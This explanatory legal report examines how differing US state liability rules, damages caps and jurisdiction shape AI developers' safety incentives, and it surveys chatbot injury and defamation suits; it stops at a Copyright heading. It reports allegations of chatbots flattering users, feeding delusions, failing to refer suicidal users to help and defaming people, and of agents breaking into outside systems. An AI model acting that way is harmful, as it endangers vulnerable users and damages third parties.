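# How Inconsistent Court Outcomes Across Jurisdictions Shape AI Developers' Safety Incentives

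## Why can the same harm lead to different outcomes in different courts?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer similar systems in many countries. When someone blames a system for an injury or a death, a court decides whether the developer has to pay. In the United States, each state has its own injury law, which both state and federal courts apply, and juries decide most cases that reach trial. A developer can therefore win in one court and lose in another over the same behaviour by the same system. Whether these differences give developers more or less reason to make their systems safer depends partly on where the differences come from. Most are much older than AI and developed in cases about cars, drugs and machinery.

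### The claims an injured person can bring

Tort law lets a person who suffers a wrongful injury claim money from whoever caused it. Product liability, a branch of tort law that also draws on some contract law, makes a maker or seller pay for injuries from defective products. It comes from the states rather than from Congress, and Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), written by defence lawyers, warns of significant differences between states.

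Injured people mostly rely on three claims, often all at once. In a negligence claim, which concerns the defendant's conduct, the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and caused the injury by breaching it. Under strict liability, the maker must pay if its product was unreasonably dangerous when it left the maker and injured someone, however careful the maker was. Breach of warranty comes from contract law and applies when goods fail to work safely for their ordinary purpose, as the seller promised they would. The seller may make this promise in words, or the law may imply it.

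Strict liability is the newest of these claims. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court introduced it in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* in 1963. Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, included it in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that courts can choose to follow. Most state courts adopted it within about a decade.

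A manufacturing defect is an error in making a particular unit, while a design defect is a flaw in the plan that every unit shares. Failure to warn means that the maker did not tell users of a risk it knew or should have known about. Because software users mostly receive identical copies, claims about AI systems tend to concern design and warnings. These claims also raise the preliminary question of whether a chatbot is a "product". In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that a chatbot app was a product as far as its design was concerned (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025, *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*).

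A successful plaintiff recovers economic damages for losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, and non-economic damages for pain, grief or the loss of a relative's company. Courts can also award punitive damages to punish and deter, normally only for conduct much worse than carelessness.

Federal law can also defeat a state claim by displacing the state law behind it, which is called preemption. This happens when Congress expressly provides for it, when state and federal law conflict, or when Congress meant to leave the states no room in that field. Makers of prescription drugs and cars raise this defence most often. Following a federal safety standard does not by itself excuse a company, though a jury may consider it.

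### Two tests of a defective design

A chatbot might keep up a long, intimate conversation with a person in crisis and never suggest outside help. Whether its design is defective can depend on which test the state's courts use.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The jury can largely rely on its own sense of what people expect of a chatbot. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the danger of the design against its benefits. Many states that use this test also require the plaintiff to prove a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change the developer could have made at tolerable cost that would have prevented the injury. The American Law Institute adopted that requirement in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* in 1998. *Product Liability in All 50 States* (2018, last updated July 2025), by the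 law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, describes the Third Restatement as generally more favorable to manufacturers, because plaintiffs need a design expert and their cases cost more to bring.

Some states offer both routes. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs use either test. It also put the burden of proof under the risk-utility test on the manufacturer, which has to show that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks. Pennsylvania's high court allowed either test in the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Tincher v. Omega Flex*, decided in 2014, and declined to adopt the *Third Restatement*. (Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer nevertheless list Pennsylvania as a *Third Restatement* state, a good reason to treat fifty-state charts as a starting point only.)

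The test a court applies affects developers' safety decisions. Under a risk-utility test, a developer can assess in advance which safeguards are available and what they cost, since a jury will later consider the same questions. Consumer expectations are much harder to predict for a technology that changes every few months. But a safer alternative may be easier to prove for software than for a physical machine, because a rival's chatbot or the developer's own next version may already contain the missing safeguard.

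### Where the states part ways

A handful of states never accepted strict product liability. The law-journal article *Products Liability* gives the usual list: Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia. Fowle (2021), in *Strictly Speaking, What Needs to Change?*, also counts five. An older survey, the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Products Liability Issues*, seems to add Colorado, but it relies on a statute about when a seller can stand in for an absent manufacturer, and Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer record Colorado as a strict liability state. The usual list is therefore accurate, with some qualifications.

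North Carolina has the plainest rule, enacted by its General Assembly in 1995: "There shall be no strict liability in tort in product liability actions." Delaware's refusal is narrower. Its leading case, *Cline v. Prowler Industries*, concerned sales of goods, as an opinion published by the Delaware Courts notes, and the state's high court had earlier allowed strict liability against a company that leased out trucks. It is unsettled what that means for software that users rent by the month. Massachusetts is on the list mostly because it uses another name for something close to strict liability. People who never bought the product can sue there for breach of implied warranty, and according to Chambers, a plaintiff's own carelessness is no defence to that claim unless the plaintiff voluntarily and unreasonably encountered the defect.

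Shared fault divides the states more sharply. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer count four states, plus the District of Columbia, that keep contributory negligence, under which a plaintiff who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. The four are Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, though Maryland and the District make an exception for strict liability claims. Twelve states use pure comparative fault, so that a plaintiff who is 70% at fault still collects 30%. Another 33 reduce the award in the same way but cut it off entirely at a threshold: in ten of them a plaintiff who is 50% at fault gets nothing, and in the other 23 the bar falls at 51%. (South Dakota has a rule of its own.)

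Limits on damages also differ by state. Faegre Drinker's *Damages Caps in Product Liability Cases* (2024) shows that most states do not cap non-economic damages for product injuries, and the constitutions of Arizona, Arkansas, Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Wyoming forbid such caps. Tennessee's cap is $750,000, or $1 million for catastrophic injuries, and Maryland's was about $890,000 in 2024. Punitive damages vary even more. Michigan, Nebraska and Washington generally do not allow them. Montana limits them to $10 million or 3% of the defendant's net worth, whichever is less, and Virginia limits them to $350,000. California, Illinois and New York set no limit, so only the federal constitution restricts awards there. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would survive review. An uncapped award might matter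 a great deal to a company with billions in revenue, for which $350,000 means little.

### Who picks the court

FindLaw's *North Carolina Is A Good Home For Responsible Manufacturers* notes that it is often hard to say which state's law governs a product case. Plaintiffs choose where to file, and they tend to pick courts where they expect sympathetic judges and generous juries. But the court must have personal jurisdiction, meaning lawful power over the particular defendant.

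Under general jurisdiction, anyone can sue a company over any claim in the state where it is incorporated or the state where it has its main office. Elsewhere, a court usually needs specific jurisdiction, which depends on a connection between that state and the dispute. Three US Supreme Court decisions outline these rules.

In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that California could not hear claims over the blood thinner Plavix from several hundred non-residents who had joined Californians in suing there. The company had its headquarters elsewhere, and the non-residents had not bought the drug, taken it or been harmed by it in California. In *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Court sided with the plaintiffs. It held that Ford could be sued in the states where its cars had crashed, even though it had first sold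 those cars in other states, because it advertised, sold and serviced the same models where the crashes happened and the victims lived. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), a Virginian sued a Virginia railway in Pennsylvania over work he had done in Virginia and Ohio. Pennsylvania required out-of-state companies to accept general jurisdiction as a condition of registering to do business, and the Court held by five votes to four that this did not violate due process. The holding applies only to states with a statute like Pennsylvania's, so Chambers goes too far in reading it as opening companies to suit in any state where they do business.

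OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so *Bristol-Myers* does not prevent an injured Texan or Virginian from suing them in a California court. *Ford* suggests that the same person can also sue at home, because the developer serves users there too.

A defendant's main response to the plaintiff's choice of court is removal, the transfer of a case from state to federal court. Federal courts can take a state-law case when every plaintiff comes from a different state than every defendant and more than $75,000 is at stake. A plaintiff can block removal by also suing a local company, or by suing the developer in its home state, because a defendant generally cannot remove a case from its own state's courts on this basis. After removal, the federal judge still applies the state's substantive law, but the rules on expert witnesses and juries can differ. Federal judges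 must screen expert witnesses for reliable methods, while some state courts ask only whether experts in the field generally accept the method. Federal civil juries must normally be unanimous, but in California state courts nine of twelve jurors are enough.

In any court, the judge may have to decide which state's law applies, a question known as choice of law. Virginia courts use the law of the place of injury. Texas courts use the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, and California courts compare how much each state's policies would suffer if its law were not applied. Different claims in one lawsuit can fall under different states' laws. In *Handy v. Uniroyal, Inc.* (1971), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware treated a warranty claim over a tyre as a matter of contract, and so looked to the law of Pennsylvania, where the sale took place.

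When hundreds of people bring similar claims, courts often gather them before one judge. Federal courts do this through multidistrict litigation, and California's courts have a similar procedure. The judge manages the exchange of documents and rules on common legal questions, but each claim remains separate and keeps its own governing law. To learn what the claims are worth, the judge and the lawyers pick a few for bellwether trials, test cases whose verdicts guide settlement of the rest. In March 2026, a California jury in one such trial, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, returned an award against two social media companies.

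### Four kinds of inconsistency

Courts sometimes reach different outcomes because the law itself differs between states. A user whose own carelessness contributed to the harm would lose a negligence claim in Alabama but collect reduced damages in New York, and both rulings would be correct. Only legislators or the states' high courts can remove this difference, because the US Supreme Court reviews state judgments only on questions of federal law. Developers can at least look these differences up.

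Judges can also read the same law differently. According to Faegre Drinker, a state trial court held Mississippi's $1 million cap on non-economic damages unconstitutional in 2012, while the federal appeals court for the region upheld it. When federal judges asked the Mississippi Supreme Court about the cap, it declined to answer because the record lacked necessary facts. Such disagreements last until a high enough court rules, which may never happen. For now, whether a chatbot is a product is unsettled in the same way.

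Juries are harder to plan for. In the early 1990s two Alabama car owners sued BMW on nearly identical facts: the company had repainted their new cars and not told them. Both juries found fraud and awarded around $4,000 in compensation, but only one added punitive damages, of $4 million. The US Supreme Court later found that award grossly excessive even after it had been halved (*BMW v. Gore*). Chambers reports a marked rise over five years in "nuclear" verdicts, those above $10 million, which juries reach mainly through non-economic and punitive damages. The firm that wrote the chapter defends manufacturers and gives no counts, so the trend deserves some caution. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), also from a defence firm, argue in *USA Trends and Developments* that volatile verdicts can make companies feel pressure to settle even when they are unlikely to lose.

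Countries differ in both their liability rules and their court procedures. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. American judges are still deciding case by case whether software is a product. European courts, however, rarely award punitive damages, seldom use juries in civil cases, and usually make the loser pay the winner's legal costs. In the United States each side normally pays its own, and injured people hire lawyers who take a share of any award and charge no fee if they lose. A European rule that favours plaintiffs may therefore produce fewer lawsuits and smaller payments than an American rule that favours them less.

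A jury's verdict sets no rule that other courts must follow. Jurors decide what happened between particular people, usually without giving reasons. As a limited exception, a judge may stop a defendant from contesting again an issue it has already fully litigated and lost, though judges tend to refuse when earlier verdicts conflict. Appeal courts do set binding rules, but only for the courts beneath them.

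Those rules develop slowly. A party can generally appeal only after a final judgment, which follows document exchange, expert evidence, the trial and post-trial motions. Appeal judges then need the full record and written arguments, and a further appeal to the highest court usually needs that court's permission. In *Tincher*, the house fire happened in 2007 and the jury gave its verdict in 2010. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court changed the test of defect in 2014 and sent the case back, and a lower appeal court ordered a new trial in 2018. An AI developer would have replaced its model many times in that period. Many cases also settle before an appeal court rules, so they produce no precedent.

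### One death in four states

In a hypothetical case, a married man of thirty with a child talks to a chatbot every day for months. When he tells it he is suicidal, it continues the conversation, agrees that his situation is hopeless and never directs him to help. He takes his own life. In this example, a jury would value his family's lost income at $1 million and their non-economic loss at $5 million, put 20% of the fault on him, and add $10 million in punitive damages if the law allowed it. The court treats the chatbot as a product, finds that it caused the death, and applies its own state's law.

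| State | Claims the family can bring | Compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Strict liability, negligence, warranty | $4.8 million | Up to $10 million, subject to review |
| Michigan | Negligence and implied warranty | About $1.7 to $1.9 million | None |
| Virginia | Negligence and implied warranty | Nothing, or $6 million | None, or $350,000 |
| Texas | Strict liability, negligence, warranty | $4.8 million | Up to $2.75 million |

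Causation would be seriously disputed everywhere. Courts long treated suicide as the dead person's own act, which broke the causal link to the defendant's earlier conduct. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), the U.S. Supreme Court denied recovery to the estate of a passenger who killed himself eight months after a train collision in Virginia had left him mentally disordered. Modern courts are more willing to consider whether the defendant's conduct led to the death, but in each state the family would still need to persuade them that it did.

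California gives the family the widest choice. They can use either test of design defect, the 20% comes off the $6 million total, and no cap applies. To get punitive damages, the estate would have to bring its own claim for what the man suffered before he died and prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence.

In Michigan, the family must show that a practical and feasible alternative existed when the developer released the system. The state's statute defines misuse to include use contrary to a warning, so a notice telling users not to rely on the chatbot in a crisis would help the developer, unless the developer could reasonably have foreseen that people would do so anyway. The statute also leaves unclear whether software is a product, because it provides only that a product "includes any and all component parts to a product".

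Michigan differs mainly in how much money the family can recover. The Michigan Legislature's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961* (1961) caps non-economic damages in product cases, with a higher limit for deaths and yearly adjustments. FlowLawyers' *Product Liability Laws in Michigan* (2026) puts the 2026 limit for a death at $1,065,000. The site is a weak source, but the figure fits the roughly $1,016,000 that Faegre Drinker gives for 2024. The cap reduces the family's $5 million to that amount, and the total depends on whether the judge subtracts the man's share of fault before or after applying the cap. The cap does not apply if the developer was grossly negligent, or knew of the defect and wilfully disregarded it, so the developer's internal test results could be worth several million dollars to the family. The family could also challenge the cap itself. *Michigan Supreme Court’s refusal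 to answer certified question leaves state’s medical malpractice* (Combs, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the court declined to say whether the state's similar caps in medical cases are constitutional.

Virginia is the harshest of the four. Suicide is still a common-law crime there, and a family cannot recover for a death that resulted from it. In *Mea v. Spiegel* (Poston, 1997), a trial judge applying the Virginia Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Wackwitz v. Roy* explained that this bar does not apply if the family proves the person was of unsound mind, because the death is then not legally suicide. Governor Abigail Spanberger has signed a bill to abolish the crime (Brown, 2026, *Governor signs bill to decriminalize suicide*), but it takes effect only on 1 July 2027 (Virginia Code, 2026, *Common-law crime of suicide abolished*). A death before then probably falls under the old rule.

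Even if the family proves unsound mind, the man's 20% share of the fault completely defeats an ordinary negligence claim under contributory negligence. His share may matter less if the jury accepts that he could not judge his own safety. The family could also claim breach of warranty. *Farish v. Courion Industries Inc*, a federal appeal decision on OpenJurist, discusses an earlier death case, *Bly v. Otis Elevator*, in which the dead man's carelessness had ended the negligence claim. His mother's warranty claim still went to the jury, which awarded her $250,000. (On appeal, the judges found an error in the jury instructions on another point.) If that reasoning covers a chatbot, the family recovers the full $6 million. But implied warranties apply to goods, and a chatbot subscription may not count as goods. The $350,000 in punitive damages would require wilful or wanton conduct, which in Virginia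 also overrides ordinary contributory negligence.

Under the Texas Statutes' *Assumption of the Risk* (2021), the state's suicide defence works only where suicide was the sole cause of the loss, and it fails if a defendant's breach of a legal standard played any part. A developer also cannot rely on the old rule against recovery by people engaged in unlawful acts. The state's Supreme Court held that the legislature's scheme for dividing up fault had replaced that rule, according to a separate opinion that Justia (2013) reproduces. Juries apply that scheme to suicides. In a case before the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2010), the jury had rejected the suicide defence but still weighed the dead man's own responsibility.

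The family can plead strict liability, since the definition in the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code's *Products Liability* chapter covers every theory, but for a design claim they must prove a safer alternative. The punitive ceiling is twice the economic damages plus the non-economic damages up to $750,000, or $200,000 if that is more. Here that makes $2.75 million. (Faegre Drinker's entry gives $750,000 as the overall maximum, but that limit applies only to the non-economic part.)

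If the jury put 60% of the fault on the man instead of 20%, the family's compensation in California would fall to $2.4 million. In Texas they would get nothing, because he was more than half responsible. Michigan bars non-economic damages above that same threshold, so they would get $400,000 there. The outcome in Virginia would not change, because 20% was already enough to defeat a negligence claim. How much blame a suicidal person bears is a highly uncertain question for a jury, and in Texas a shift from 50% to 51% would cost this family $3 million in compensation.

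The family does not have to accept its own state's law either. Virginians could sue a Californian developer in California, where it can always be sued, and ask the judge to apply Californian law. The developer would argue for Virginian law because the man lived and died in Virginia. It ordinarily could not remove the case to federal court, so a state trial judge would choose between the two laws, and an appeal court might not review that choice until after the trial.

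## What have courts decided about harm from AI systems, and where do they disagree?

No chatbot injury case appears to have reached a jury verdict by early December 2026. Most rulings so far come from the early stages of lawsuits, and their significance depends on the stage. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. On a motion for summary judgment, which usually follows the exchange of evidence, the judge asks whether anything is left for a jury to decide. A developer that loses a motion to dismiss may have to hand over internal documents, but the court has not yet decided any facts against it.

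### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III took his own life after months of intimate, sexualised exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims.

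Judge Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore bring product liability claims over how the company built Character.AI, but not over the content of a conversation alone.

The company also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the company compared its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which courts protect. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, and she left room to change her mind once she had evidence about how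 the system works. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes the odd result that the company could defend its users' right to receive something the court thought might not be speech.

Lawyers on the plaintiffs' side have read the ruling generously. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, says the judge held that the company's language model is a product and not merely a service, which is broader than her actual holding. *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, a commentary in Bloomberg Law, calls the ruling "a complete game-changer". That seems too strong for one trial judge's ruling under Florida law, on facts she had to assume. The free-speech group FIRE argued for early appellate review of the speech question in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The parties settled in January 2026 without an appellate decision on either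 the product question or the speech question.

### The injury suits against OpenAI

Most of the injury suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at sixteen, sued there on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict liability and negligence. Seven more suits followed in California courts by mid-November, and those plaintiffs asked for a single judge to manage all eight.

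Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on 3 February 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the eight cases with four later ones as coordinated proceeding 5431, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the original eight concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, and four of the eight include negligence per se, a theory under which breaking a statute replaces proof of carelessness. The plaintiffs' memorandum cites California's laws against assisting suicide and involuntary manslaughter.

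Judge Murphy's order recommended San Francisco as the site, named the appeals court that would review the proceeding, and stayed every case until a coordination judge took over. This is much more modest than the account in National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), which presents the case as one that will rewrite the law. The stay covered challenges to the pleadings, which delayed the first point at which a Californian judge might have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. The proceeding appears to have produced no merits ruling or trial date since. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still described the families as finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

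OpenAI supported coordination, as did the seven newer plaintiffs, whose lawyers argued that one judge would avoid "the prospect of inconsistent rulings". The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which acts for the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. The family alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Coordination cannot remove the risk of inconsistent rulings in that case, because Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 to drop the federal suit in favour of the state one. Two courts may therefore decide whether the same conversations caused the deaths.

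The San Francisco group of cases keeps growing, and many of the plaintiffs live far away. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits there on 14 October 2026, including one concerning Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother has sued in California state court over her daughter's suicide. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has also sued there over medical advice that he alleges led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. All of them can sue OpenAI in its home state, but the judge may have to decide which jurisdiction's law governs each claim.

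The main exception to this pull towards California is the litigation over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Three suits in federal court in Florida allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of them, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it argued against all three that a chatbot maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow has replied that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled.

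### The suits by state governments

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expected other plaintiffs to use the complaint as a model whether or not it succeeded. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each brought similar claims against OpenAI in their own state's courts. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in state court that month (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

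*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

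These are consumer protection claims, which avoid several problems the families face. A state that proves deception generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. OpenAI will also struggle to move the cases to federal court on the ground that the parties are from different states, because a state government is not a citizen of any state for that purpose. The attorneys general had some choice of where to file, and Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia all filed outside the county that contains the state capital.

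### The disputed questions

The injury suits turn on five questions. On most of them, lawyers have filed arguments and no judge has answered.

| Question | Courts that have ruled | Where it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a product? | Federal court in Florida (*Garcia*): yes, for design claims | Florida State shooting suits, San Francisco cases |
| Is its output protected speech? | *Garcia*: not prepared to say so at the pleading stage | Florida State shooting suits, San Francisco cases |
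| Does Section 230 protect its answers? | None squarely | Everywhere |
| Did it cause the suicide or the violence? | None after hearing evidence | Every death case |
| Does the developer owe a duty to people its users harm? | None on chatbots | Florida State shooting suits, the Adams and Soelberg cases |

**Product or service.** *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) supports OpenAI's argument in Florida. Two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms picked and ate poisonous ones, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, held that the ideas in a book are not a product for strict liability. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them more like a compass, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A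 chatbot answering a question about mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, but it is less clear how the distinction applies to one that keeps a lonely teenager talking until three in the morning.

If the Florida court hearing the shooting suits does not follow Judge Conway, two federal judges in one state will have given opposite answers on whether a chatbot is a product. George Mason University (2026) leaves open whether Florida's aggressive stance towards chatbot makers will make it a leader or an outlier. A ruling that chatbots are not products would end the plaintiffs' strict liability claims but probably not much else, because negligence does not require a product. Judges in the California social media cases split in roughly this way in 2023. The state judge held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue, while the federal judge assessed the platforms feature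 by feature.

Plaintiffs have learned to describe what went wrong without quoting the chatbot. The memorandum in the San Francisco cases lists a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, a tendency to flatter and agree, persistent efforts to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability. Some of these are plainly design rather than speech. Flattery is less clear, because plaintiffs can show it to a jury only by reading out what the chatbot wrote.

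Free-speech advocates object that a lawsuit over design can end up controlling content. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the concern that, if chatbot output had no free-speech protection, a government could forbid chatbots to recognise more than two genders. Free Speech Center at MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* argues that developers facing broad liability for advice will restrict what their models can say, starting with some of the information people find most useful. That could well happen, but the argument is weaker against claims over missing age checks or crisis referrals, which a developer can add without removing any information from adults.

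Section 230 protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content, but a service that helps to create the content loses the protection. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes lower courts as reaching varying conclusions about AI, but the decisions are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because removing other people's words is different from helping to write them. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the federal court for the Northern District of California held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate users' posts. In *Bouck v. Meta* (24 March 2026), the same court considered investment scams that had reached victims through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. According to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), the court answered "relatively easily" that offering AI enhancements to a deceptive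 advertisement counts as taking part in what makes it illegal.

On that reasoning, Section 230 should not cover a chatbot's own answers, though no court seems to have decided the point. Defendants' choices also suggest that the statute does not apply. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in *Garcia*, which a commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) took as a sign that the industry doubts the defence. Google did not rely on it either when it tried to end a defamation suit in Delaware in 2026.

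**Causation.** The main factual dispute appears in OpenAI's November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, where the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). His parents allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, it helps their design claim most, because it suggests that the company had already built a feasible alternative, but it does not prove that blocking a conversation would have saved him.

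Suicide cases involving AI chatbots have transcripts, sometimes thousands of pages long, while most other suicide cases have no full record of what the defendant told the person who died. Both sides will quote from the same transcripts, and juries in different courts could easily disagree about how to weigh a hundred referrals to a helpline against a handful of terrible replies.

**Duty to third parties.** When a user hurts someone else, the plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care to a person who may never have used the app. States differ on when such a duty exists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who should realise that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect the victim. A Florida appeals court declined to follow it in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991).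 But under the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk generally has to guard against it. The shooting cases may therefore depend on whether the judge sees OpenAI as a bystander that failed to warn or as the source of the risk. OpenAI's statement that it could not have known about the plan is an argument against both theories.

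The Ninth Circuit came close to addressing damage done by an AI system itself in an August 2026 ruling under the federal hacking statute. According to Techdirt, the court said that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing", but it can still be difficult to determine which person. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over agents that had broken into outside systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an order from a San Francisco court rather than damages, so the plaintiffs do not need a victim who can prove a duty.

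### False statements about people

Courts have gone further with defamation, the law on false statements that damage a reputation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. The journalist did not believe it. On 19 May 2025, two days before the *Garcia* ruling, a Georgia trial court gave OpenAI summary judgment. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings ChatGPT displayed, and that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect this falsehood.

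The activist Robby Starbuck did better in Delaware. He alleges that Google's AI tools made 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault, stalking and taking part in the attack on the US Capitol. Google relied on *Walters* in moving to dismiss, but Judge Meghan Adams denied the motion in full on 24 July 2026.

Much of the gap between the two outcomes is procedural. As Adams (2026) points out in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Georgia court ruled after discovery, and Walters had not rebutted the expert evidence about the warnings. Judge Adams had only a complaint, which did not mention any disclaimer. Delaware's pleading standard is also very low, requiring only that success be possible, while federal courts require that it be plausible. Judge Adams applied the Delaware standard exactly. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to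 giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and to having a deliberate bias against people like him. Language models readily invent such confessions, as Google pointed out, but she would not rule out at this stage that the system's account of itself was accurate.

Two differences are more substantive. Google said that the Georgia court had asked whether the recipient actually believed the statement, and Judge Adams replied that Delaware law does not require such belief. Starbuck had also written to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements, while nobody had warned OpenAI about Walters. As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually prove by clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the risk, and an ignored complaint is a natural way to prove this. The Georgia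 ruling therefore encourages developers to display a prominent disclaimer, and the Delaware ruling encourages them to maintain a working system for correcting reported errors, though a developer could do both quite cheaply.

In Minnesota, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results, falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading this, which would supply the evidence missing in Walters that someone believed the false statement and that it caused a loss. The court had not ruled on liability by late 2025.

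German courts have given disclaimers less weight. In a temporary injunction that became public in June 2026, a Munich court barred Google from spreading false claims about two local publishers through AI Overviews. It treated the summaries as Google's own content, so the rules that protect search engines did not apply, and it rejected the argument that users can check the sources themselves (The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026)). Oxford Law Blogs (2026) adds that the court refused to limit the order to Germany. The same article finds that courts took a consistent approach in Frankfurt and Hamburg in September 2025 and in Hamm in May 2026, applying competition law in two of the cases and personality rights in the third. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the matter nationally.

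### Copyright

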